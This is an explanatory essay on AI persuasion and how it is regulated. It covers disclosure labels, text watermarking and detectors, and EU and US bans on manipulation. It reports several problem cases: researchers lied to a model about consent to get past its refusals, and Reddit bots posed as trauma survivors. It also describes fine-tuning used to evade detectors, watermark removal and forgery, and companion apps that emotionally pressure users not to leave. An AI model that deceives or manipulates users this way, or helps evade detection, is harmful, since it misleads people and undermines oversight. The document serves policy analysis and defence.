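People who distrust a source do not always distrust its argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people thought an adviser less competent after learning that it was an AI but were just as willing to use its advice. In another experiment, people rated arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, but such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring whether the arguments changed people's minds.

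Labels on images do affect belief: *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that a photograph serves as evidence only if a camera recorded the scene. Much text can be checked without knowing who wrote it, such as a statement of what a tram line costs. By the same reasoning, a label should matter more for text that depends on the writer's experience, such as a patient's account of an operation or a customer's review. The experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test text of that kind.

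Engagement with a post (liking, sharing or commenting on it) often falls when an AI label appears. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School with almost 700 people. The label "AI-generated" reduced emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts and 27 for informative posts. The falls were roughly half as large when the label said AI had only enhanced the post.

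The effect seems smaller on real platforms. Carney, Riveros and Tully studied TikTok after it introduced a disclosure policy and ran eight experiments. They found that people felt less connected to creators who disclosed AI use, partly because they thought the creators had put in less effort. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* reports that posts that disclosed AI use received 7 to 8 per cent fewer likes. An earlier and smaller comparison, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found no significant difference on TikTok. It also found that 58 per cent of the AI content in one sample and 41 per cent in another had no label.

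Creators who do not disclose may even gain from using AI. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used detection software to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for AI involvement. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts received 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments, or about one extra reaction for a typical post. Most of the difference arose because the posts were longer and contained fewer links, so AI may not have made the writing itself more appealing. Still, authors have a reason not to disclose their AI use if it benefits them slightly and disclosure carries a small penalty.

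### The bots on Change My View

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. It had 3.8 million members in 2025, and its rules banned undisclosed AI-generated comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers broke that rule to test whether AI could change people's minds. They posted 1,783 AI-written comments from dozens of accounts, according to The Decoder. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a researcher reviewed the comments before posting them.

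404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some of the bots posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An AI label would have made these claims unpersuasive, because no machine can have had such experiences. The researchers also told the model, falsely, that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics. A provider that relies on its model to refuse harmful requests is vulnerable to this kind of lie.

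The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, according to a news report by Vivian Ho (2025). An article from the University of Melbourne suggests that Reddit may have detected some of the accounts earlier. Even if it had, the forum's disclosure rule failed for four months because the moderators could not tell who was breaking it.

The researchers admitted breaking the rule but argued that the importance of the subject justified it. The university's ethics committee formally warned the project's leader, although it judged the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action, and that the university said the results would not be published. The episode is therefore better evidence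 about detecting bots than about how well they persuade.

Neither law would clearly have prevented this use of bots. The bots were not selling anything or seeking votes, so California's law probably did not apply. The European duties had not yet taken effect, and the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that researchers build and use solely for scientific research. The duties would apply to a commercial operator who did the same thing in the European Union today, but that operator might be just as hard to catch. The forum's rule covered more than either law, but the forum had less power to enforce it.

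### A right to know

Deceiving people about whom they are talking to may wrong them even if it doesn't change their opinions. A Change My View user who wrote a careful reply to a supposed assault survivor gave time and sympathy to a person who did not exist. The user might also have told the "survivor" something private. On this view, people are entitled to know when they are dealing with a machine because they have to decide how to treat it. An experiment that measures only agreement cannot detect this kind of harm.

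Labels may also reduce influence because a voter who sees that a text comes from a bot may delete it. Most experiments don't measure this effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, and they acknowledge that in a real campaign people could ignore it or leave. Since campaigns already struggle to hold people's attention, losing these readers could matter more than any change in how persuasive the conversation is. Gallegos and colleagues conclude that reduced persuasion should not be the main reason for requiring labels, and mention helping people choose what to read as another purpose.

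*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under European law, cites research in which people valued labels and preferred to have all AI-generated content on social media labelled. But it also cites evidence that labels can reduce belief in true claims and increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. People may come to assume that a person wrote anything unlabelled, an assumption that would often be wrong under the editorial exemption.

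The exemption is hard to reconcile with a right to know that AI wrote an article, because readers do not learn this from an editor's approval. The exemption makes good sense if readers are mainly entitled to accurate text and someone to hold responsible. Politicians have long delivered speeches that others wrote, and few voters feel cheated. The case for a notice is stronger in conversation, where people reply, confide in the speaker and may come to depend on it.

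A right to know might also require more than the word "AI". In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), Prajod reports that 34 news readers suggested short labels that open to show more detail, and a display of how much of an article AI had written. For persuasive chatbots, the most useful details are probably who is paying and what they want. Berg would have little incentive to disclose these details if disclosure halved her bot's effect, so voters are unlikely to learn them unless the law requires it.

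## Hidden marks and detectors

A publisher who has checked an AI-written article may lawfully omit the visible label, and a dishonest publisher may omit it even when the law requires it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act therefore separately requires providers to put a software-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and to make the output detectable as artificial. If AI wrote a long post for Anna Berg's campaign, the post should carry a hidden mark even when it needs no visible label.

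### What providers must mark

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), a provider that marks its text but offers no way to detect the mark has not complied. Marks and detectors must be reliable, meaning accurate on unaltered text, and robust, meaning they still work after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack. They must also help people recognise AI output and be interoperable, so that people can check content from different companies. The Act requires all this only as far as it is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art.

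The Commission exempts spellchecking, light polishing and translation from the marking duty because, it says, they do not substantially change what the author wrote. Source code, single words and technical documents that stay inside a company are also exempt. The duty covers summaries, rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning, and text that a person and an AI wrote together.

Providers can mark a file by attaching metadata, a record stored alongside the content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting the duty, requires a digital signature on this record so that anyone can tell if it has changed. A PDF or Word document can hold such a record, but a chat message or a paragraph on a website is only a sequence of characters and has no place for one. If Berg's campaign copies a paragraph from a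 PDF into a social media post, the metadata is not copied with it. For such text, which the code calls free-form text, signatories rely on a watermark in the words themselves.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signatories can use its measures to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to justify their own methods to national authorities. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

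### How a watermark gets into the text

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the "green list" method in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to randomly select part of the vocabulary as a new green list. It slightly raises the probability of every token on that list, then draws a token as usual.

In the earlier example about the tram, the model gave "quieter" a probability of 30 per cent, "cleaner" 25 and "richer" 10. Suppose that "cleaner" and "richer" are green, along with half of the remaining probability. If the software doubles the weight of green tokens, "cleaner" rises to about 33 per cent and "quieter" falls to about 20. Over a few hundred tokens, green tokens appear more often than they would by chance. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without running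 the model.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These methods change only the source of the randomness used to choose words, whereas a green list makes some words more likely than the model's own probabilities would. A choice between "quieter" and "cleaner", ordinarily made with a random number, instead depends on the key and the few preceding words.

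Google DeepMind's published method resembles a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may enter more than once. In each round, the software uses the key to give every candidate a random-looking score, and the higher scorer in each pair advances. The scores don't depend on meaning, so over many sentences each token wins about as often as the model would have chosen it. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether the tokens in a text score higher than chance would explain.

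Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows the digits can later work out how the game was played.

Both methods work only where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so a watermark can't influence the choice. Factual passages therefore carry a weaker mark than loosely worded ones, and computer code generally carries a weaker mark than prose. This makes watermarks less useful for detecting political persuasion, since the most persuasive messages in the experiments made many factual claims. Even a factual message leaves some freedom in its wording, though.

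### Why short posts are hard to identify

A green-list detector has to decide whether a text contains more green tokens than luck would produce. Let T be the number of tokens, g the number on the green list, and γ the share that chance alone would put there. The score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance. A score of 2 therefore means the count is two standard deviations above the expected number.

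Suppose γ is 0.5 and 65 per cent of the tokens in a marked text are green. A 200-token text then has 130 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. A 40-token text has 26 green tokens, compared with 20 expected by chance, and z is only about 1.9.

| Length in tokens | Matches expected by chance | Matches at 65 per cent | z | Human texts in a million that would score as high |
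|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 26 | 1.9 | About 29,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 3.0 | About 1,350 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | About 11 |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 6.0 | Fewer than 1 |

The last column uses the normal curve, which is only approximate for short texts. An exact calculation for 40 tokens gives about 40,000 false alarms. The table illustrates the statistics of a green list. Claude's scoring uses a different method.

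A platform that flagged every 40-token post scoring at least 1.9 would falsely accuse tens of thousands of people in every million who wrote their own posts. It would also miss about half of the marked posts, because 65 per cent is only the average share of green tokens in a marked post. To avoid false accusations, the platform could require a score of 4.2, but a post would then need 34 green tokens out of 40, and fewer than one marked post in 200 would have that many.

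The rate of matches matters as much as the length. If a factual text gave the software so little choice that only 55 per cent of the tokens were green, the text would need about 1,800 tokens to reach the score that the looser text reached with 200.

Short social media posts are therefore the hardest text to identify, so the code requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Its drafters judged that current methods reach basic reliability at about that length, and they expect the threshold to fall as the methods improve. If a shorter text is in a file that supports metadata, the provider must still attach the signed record.

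The code would not require a watermark on any of the 40,000 short messages that Berg's campaign sends to open conversations. It would have required one on the 200-word messages in the persuasion experiments and on many of the replies that were more persuasive than those of elite debaters.

A platform can partly overcome the problem by examining many posts together. Five differently worded 40-token posts from one account give about as much evidence as a single 200-token text, if the same marked model wrote all five. This could help expose a hundred fake commuters who each post a few sentences about the tram. But a voter who sees only one post cannot use this method, and it works only if providers mark short texts that the code exempts.

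A provider could also log everything its system writes and compare suspicious posts with the log. This would work for short text as long as nobody had changed it much. The code allows logging as a supplement to a watermark but not as a substitute, with limits on how long companies keep the data and some control for users. People tell chatbots so much in private that a permanent archive of the replies might be more dangerous than the unmarked posts it would help to find.

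### Claude's watermark in practice

Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August 2026. It says it is applying the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. So a campaign in Ohio that uses Claude gets marked text because of a European law. Article 50(2) did not require worldwide marking, as United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out. The worldwide rollout is an example of the "Brussels effect", in which companies find it easier to follow a European rule everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe.

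Anthropic's help article *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support text watermarks, from the old Opus 3 to the current Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic warns that some customer settings may make the mark unreliable for six older models. The watermark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The firm that sells Berg's texting tool could therefore rely on Anthropic's mark if it built the tool on one of these models.

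Claude attaches a different mark to files, called a Content Credential. This is a signed note in the metadata that follows C2PA, an open standard also used in cameras and photo-editing software. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, takes the code's advice on recording where content came from to mean C2PA and a related standard. Anyone can check a file for Claude's credential with a free tool. Saving the file in another format or taking a screenshot may remove the credential.

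Access to the text detector is much more restricted. Anthropic offers it to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Some companies that need to check their own output can use it too. Anthropic plans to expand access over time.

Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who may be exposed to generated content should be able to check it. For free-form text, however, the code lets companies restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, because a weak result could mislead the public. The restriction is supposed to end when more reliable methods become standard. Until then, a voter who receives a suspicious message cannot test it for Claude's mark, and Berg's opponent would probably have to ask a journalist. Moderators of a forum such as Change My View are not on Anthropic's list either,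 unless they qualify as a civil society group.

A detected mark indicates that Claude probably processed the text at some point. It does not show that Claude came up with the ideas, that nobody has changed the text since, or that the claims in the text are true. The detector also cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up or translate a press release might give it an AI signature.

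That risk grows with the number of words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects ten commas in a speech, almost every word is still the author's and there is probably too little signal to detect. If it translates the speech, it chooses every word and the translation carries a full watermark. The Commission does not require marks on translations, so Claude's watermark covers more text than the law requires. If a councillor writes a speech in Polish and has Claude translate it into German, a detector could link the translation to AI even though she wrote the speech herself.

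The absence of a mark proves even less, because a person may have written the text, or it may be too short or too heavily edited to test, or come from an older model or another company's system. Anthropic's detector recognises only Anthropic's key, so a fact-checker may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories must address this problem by 2 February 2027. The code allows them to agree on a common way to send text to different detectors, add a public signal that identifies the right detector, build a shared detector, or use another solution that works comparably well.

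Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation. This protects people who use Claude to write anonymously, and the Commission's guidelines warn providers not to process information about a text's creator in order to mark it. But a regulator who found Claude's mark in a hundred posts about the tram could not tell from it which campaign had ordered them.

### Google, OpenAI and China

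Google began earlier, and voluntarily. It has used SynthID to watermark text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but was hesitant to release it, partly because it worried that doing so might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Two years later, Axios reported that OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio.

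A company that marks its text when its rivals don't may lose customers who would rather nobody knew they used AI. A legal duty on every provider removes much of that disadvantage, which is a good argument for legislating instead of waiting for voluntary action. But the duty has this effect only if authorities enforce it against all the large companies, and the transition period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026.

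China's earlier rules rely less on watermarks. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, combine visible and hidden labels. A chatbot or writing service must place a notice in the text or next to it on the screen. The provider must also record in the file's metadata that AI generated the content, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

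| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark in a file | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the voluntary code | Metadata required |
| Hidden mark in free-form text | Watermark above 200 tokens, under the voluntary code | Watermark encouraged |
| Duty of platforms to look for marks | None under Article 50 | Required |

Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and tell users when they find it. If the metadata is missing but the person posting declares that AI made the content, the platform must describe the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds other signs of generation, it must describe the content as suspected AI. Users can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

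The duty on platforms fills a gap in the European rules, which let a social network ignore a hidden mark it could show to readers. The duty probably works better for images than for short posts, because text loses its metadata when someone pastes it into a post. If the user declares nothing, the platform then has to judge from the wording whether AI wrote the text.

### Detectors that have no key

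Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero make this kind of judgement by looking for habits that AI models happen to have, whereas a watermark detector looks for a pattern that the provider added on purpose. For example, Anthropic says Claude and other models use the word "quietly" more often than people would expect. Other detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do.

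Such habits can change. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested what happens when a propagandist imitates ordinary users. The researchers, at the National Research Council of Canada, were particularly concerned about astroturfing, in which a few people fake widespread support for a cause.

The researchers collected 11,000 tweets about 11 controversial subjects, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. The tweets were all from before March 2022, when few people were using AI to write them. The researchers then generated 505,159 posts with two OpenAI models and two of Meta's open-weight Llama models. They also fine-tuned each model on either 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets to make it write more like a typical user. This took at most three hours and cost no more than $26 per model.

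Each test contained equal numbers of human and AI posts, so guessing would be right about half the time. These are the results for GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets:

| Who judged the posts | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on posts from the same model | 99.9 per cent | 71.6 per cent |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5 per cent | 49.4 per cent |
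| Human readers | 61.2 per cent | 53.9 per cent |

The first detector was trained on sample posts, which a propagandist would be unlikely to supply in practice. GPTZero had no such training and did no better than guessing after the fine-tuning. None of the ready-made detectors scored above 61 per cent on posts from any fine-tuned model.

Ordinary GPT-4o posts were easy to recognise because they were longer than most people's tweets and contained far more emojis. They also used more hashtags but seldom mentioned other users or included links. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. Detectors trained on posts from a similar model were less accurate than those trained on posts from the model itself. For the smallest Llama model, accuracy fell from 86.4 to 78.2 per cent when the training posts came from a version that differed only in the number of tweets used to fine-tune it.

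The study covers short English posts and models that are now old, and it did not test Pangram, today's best detector. Longer posts would probably be easier to classify, but the researchers did not try to evade detection, and a determined propagandist might be harder to catch.

The code's drafters were similarly cautious about this approach, which they called forensic detection. They did not consider it mature enough to satisfy Article 50(2). Signatories may add a forensic detector to their watermark detector but cannot use it as a replacement.

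Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly accuse some groups more often than others, including people with different language skills. They recommend treating a detector's result as one piece of evidence and also looking at how accounts behave, such as how often they post and whether they act together.

One clear advantage of a watermark is that it does not depend on a model sounding like a machine, so a company that hosts a customer's fine-tuned model could in principle still mark everything the model writes.

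### Rewritten text and open-weight models

Rewriting weakens a watermark because it replaces the words that carry it. Light editing will probably leave enough of those words for a detector to recognise the watermark, but a complete rewrite will not. Translation has the same effect as a complete rewrite, unless the translating system adds its own mark. Under the code, marks should survive paraphrasing and translation as far as technically feasible, which for text is currently not very far.

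United Nations University also reports that researchers have put false watermarks on human writing. This could be more harmful than removing a real one. Someone could use a forged watermark to discredit a genuine witness or a rival's speech, and the victim would struggle to prove that no AI was involved. A regulator or newspaper should therefore look for other evidence, such as earlier drafts, before accusing anyone based on a detected watermark.

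Anyone who runs an open-weight model also controls the software that selects its words, and can leave the watermark out. A European campaign that did this with its own chatbot would breach Article 50(2), but a covert influence operation abroad would have no reason to comply, and European authorities would struggle to reach it.

The code cannot make every later user keep a watermark that a developer builds in. For open-source releases, signatories commit only to advising users in the documentation against removing metadata marks. The human-rights group WITNESS (2026), commenting on the second draft, asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models. Stricter terms might influence businesses that want to obey the law, but they would do little to stop someone who has already downloaded the weights and intends to deceive.

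Even with these limits, hidden marks may be worth having for ordinary uses. Most people who ask an assistant to write something will not disguise the result, so a newspaper could check whether a long submission came straight from a chatbot, and a researcher could estimate how much of a website's text did. Catching a determined propagandist is much harder, because the mark has to survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

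### Does watermarking harm the writing?

After Anthropic's announcement, some critics argued that a watermark must make text worse because it influences the choice of words. They reasoned that if the model's first choice was the best one, any change would be for the worse. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the criticism.

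The critics' reasoning applies better to a green list than to Claude's watermark. A green list makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities. SynthID-Text replaces one source of randomness with another in a draw that would have been random anyway. A model that would have written "quieter" 30 per cent of the time should still do so about 30 per cent of the time, on average.

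Google DeepMind watermarked the text in a portion of its Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

This evidence comes from companies that use the method, and a thumbs up is a crude measure of prose. A small loss of quality in poetry could go undetected in an average over millions of questions about recipes and spreadsheets. Using the same key for everyone might also make answers to similar requests slightly more alike, which no reader of a single answer would notice. Still, the critics have offered an argument from principle, while the evidence against them includes two comparisons with actual readers,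 and their premise does not fit the method Claude uses. On present evidence, any harm to ordinary prose is probably too small for readers to notice.

The dispute would become more serious if regulators wanted to identify shorter posts. A provider could make these easier to identify by favouring the green-list words more strongly. If this raised the rate of matches from 65 to 80 per cent, a 40-token post would score about 3.8, not far below the 200-token text in the earlier example. But the software would then more often override the word the model rated most likely, and a single awkward word is easy to notice in such a short post.

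## Bans on manipulation: a general standard or a list of forbidden behaviours

A ban on manipulation restricts how a text may influence people, whereas labels and watermarks help them find out where it came from. Lawmakers can write such a ban as a general standard or as a list of forbidden behaviours. The European Union chose a general standard. It forbids AI manipulation that does significant harm, and authorities decide case by case what qualifies. Several American states have instead listed things that a companion chatbot must not do, especially with children.

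### The European standard

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. A system breaks it only if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
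4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to unintended effects. The Act does not define any of the three techniques. Most of the detail comes from the Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025.

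Subliminal techniques use signals that people cannot consciously perceive, such as an image flashed during a video, so they rarely matter for text. Manipulative techniques objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or personal weaknesses. The Commission does not read the word "purposefully" as requiring that a person intended to manipulate. The ban can therefore apply when a model learns manipulative behaviour from its training data, or from training that rewards replies people rate highly. A provider does not breach the ban if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken appropriate precautions.

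A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors need not count as deceptive if the provider warns users about them, builds in safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas. The Commission names elections as one such area, so Anna Berg's campaign could not rely on this excuse if its bot produced made-up figures about the tram. Telling voters that the bot is an AI lowers the risk of deception, but a chatbot with this disclosure can still break the ban.

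For the second and third conditions, the Commission borrows from European consumer law. An authority has to show that the technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the targeted group, but does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. If the system tailors its messages to one person, the authority may consider the effect on that person instead.

The Commission says an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few users of any chatbot understand how it affects them, so the ban, read literally, would cover much ordinary persuasion. The Commission avoids this by excluding lawful persuasion and minor influences. It also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of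 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The requirement of significant harm, which may be physical, psychological or financial, excludes the most cases. Authorities should consider the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and their vulnerability, and whether the harm builds up or can be reversed. Manipulation without such harm is legal under the Act. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the discomfort of quitting does not count as significant harm.

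Companion chatbots can be either allowed or banned. The Commission would allow one that seems human and keeps users engaged, unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Its example of psychological harm is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. An authority enforcing it does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, but must still show likely significant harm. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, because anyone may experience it. A companion app that exploits an adult's loneliness would therefore be prohibited only if it breached the general ban.

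Both bans apply even to open-source systems, which are exempt from much of the Act. The Commission expects providers of general chatbots to build in safeguards against forbidden manipulation and to prohibit it in their terms of use, so a company's usage policy is part of how it complies with the law.

### Slow harm, diffuse harm and accurate text

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, the legal scholar Krook (2025) argues that the ban will probably fail against harm that builds up through long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot might reinforce someone's despair over months, in conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that accumulate. The Commission confirms this in its guidelines, noting that psychological harm may take time to become apparent and that the timing does not matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely.

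The difficulty is proving that the technique plausibly changed the person's behaviour and that this change plausibly led to the harm. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as when private events make a user depressed. People who depend heavily on a chatbot often have other troubles, so a company will usually be able to suggest another cause. Krook's criticism is therefore more convincing as a prediction about evidence than as a reading of the law.

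A more serious gap in the standard itself concerns small harms to many people. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how many people a system affects, but adds that the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. Suppose a shopping assistant manipulates a million customers into spending an extra €3 each. The company gains €3 million, but no customer has suffered a significant loss, so the ban probably does not apply. European consumer law has no such threshold and could still apply to the shop.

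Politics has less protection of this kind. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that automated profiling for political targeting might significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. This supports the warning by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind that a test applied to one person at a time may miss harm to society.

Accurate text can also mislead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy when they judge generated text. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people can come to trust a more accurate system so much that they stop checking what it tells them. A rule that tested only for false statements would miss a financial chatbot that described the real advantages of a risky investment but left out the risks.

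Under Article 5(1)(a), a manipulative technique need not involve a false statement. The Commission's definition of deception includes misleading information, and its guidelines cite a consumer ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. If a company's chatbot gave accurate but one-sided advice and a saver lost a large sum because of it, the accuracy would not by itself protect the company. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges, so the court has the final word on whether this reading is right.

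### Enforcement and amendment in 2026

Companies had to obey the ban for 18 months before it became enforceable on 2 August 2026. In May, EU countries were still choosing the authorities that would enforce it, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission can now also investigate breaches through its AI Office, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a national authority. No case under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have become public by early December, but four months is too short for that to show much about how the ban will work.

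The May report reviewed whether the list of banned practices needed changing. Most of the countries consulted saw no need, mainly because they had no experience of applying it. Just over 10 per cent of the 547 organisations and individuals who answered a public consultation proposed further bans. One proposal would have banned AI-generated personas for political messaging, but the European Commission did not consider them harmful enough to prohibit.

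The Commission also examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. It found that the existing bans did not cover systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The general standard on manipulation did not apply because these systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. Legislators have since extended the list with a specific ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

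The Commission did not add a ban for companion chatbots. It believes the existing bans already cover the most harmful ones, as well as the most harmful cases of addictive design and "dark patterns", which are interfaces that trick or push people into choices they did not intend. It plans to monitor all three.

### How companion apps say goodbye

Emotional pressure at the end of a conversation is one of the few manipulative behaviours of companion chatbots that researchers have counted. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye, instead of just closing the app, in between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. From a goodbye, the app can detect that the user is about to leave while there is still time to respond.

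The researchers tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times for each app and classified the replies. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively in 59 per cent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. The average for these five was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

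The audit shows how the apps treated new users after a short chat, but not whether the companies intended the behaviour. A model trained on human writing may produce clingy replies to a goodbye without being instructed to, and on some of these apps users create the characters. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can prevent such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave immediately or continue for up to ten more minutes.

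| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps that used this tactic | Average time in the chat afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | Not applicable | 16 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34 per cent | 43 seconds |
| Says that it needs the user | 21 per cent | 42 seconds |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20 per cent | 55 seconds |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16 per cent | 98 seconds |
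| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play, and refuses to let go | 13 per cent | 63 seconds |

Some apps also ignored the goodbye, a sixth tactic that the experiment did not include. The paper's headline figure, that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, fits the number of messages people sent, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.6 after the hint. But the longest average stay was only about six times that of the control group.

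Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, so part of the extra time was spent trying to get away. Many were polite about it. One participant, told that Jessie feared being alone, offered reassurance before going.

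Another experiment found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using an app and to criticise it to others, especially if the language was needy or coercive. Customers may therefore punish the crudest tactics without a law, but they have less reason to object to the hint, which kept people longest and seldom provoked a complaint.

### What the chatbot laws forbid

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared all twelve laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

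| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All twelve |
| Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | All twelve |
| Give extra protection to minors | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Have a further procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon |
| Use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages | Colorado, and Georgia in some cases |
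| Stop the chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user | Washington |

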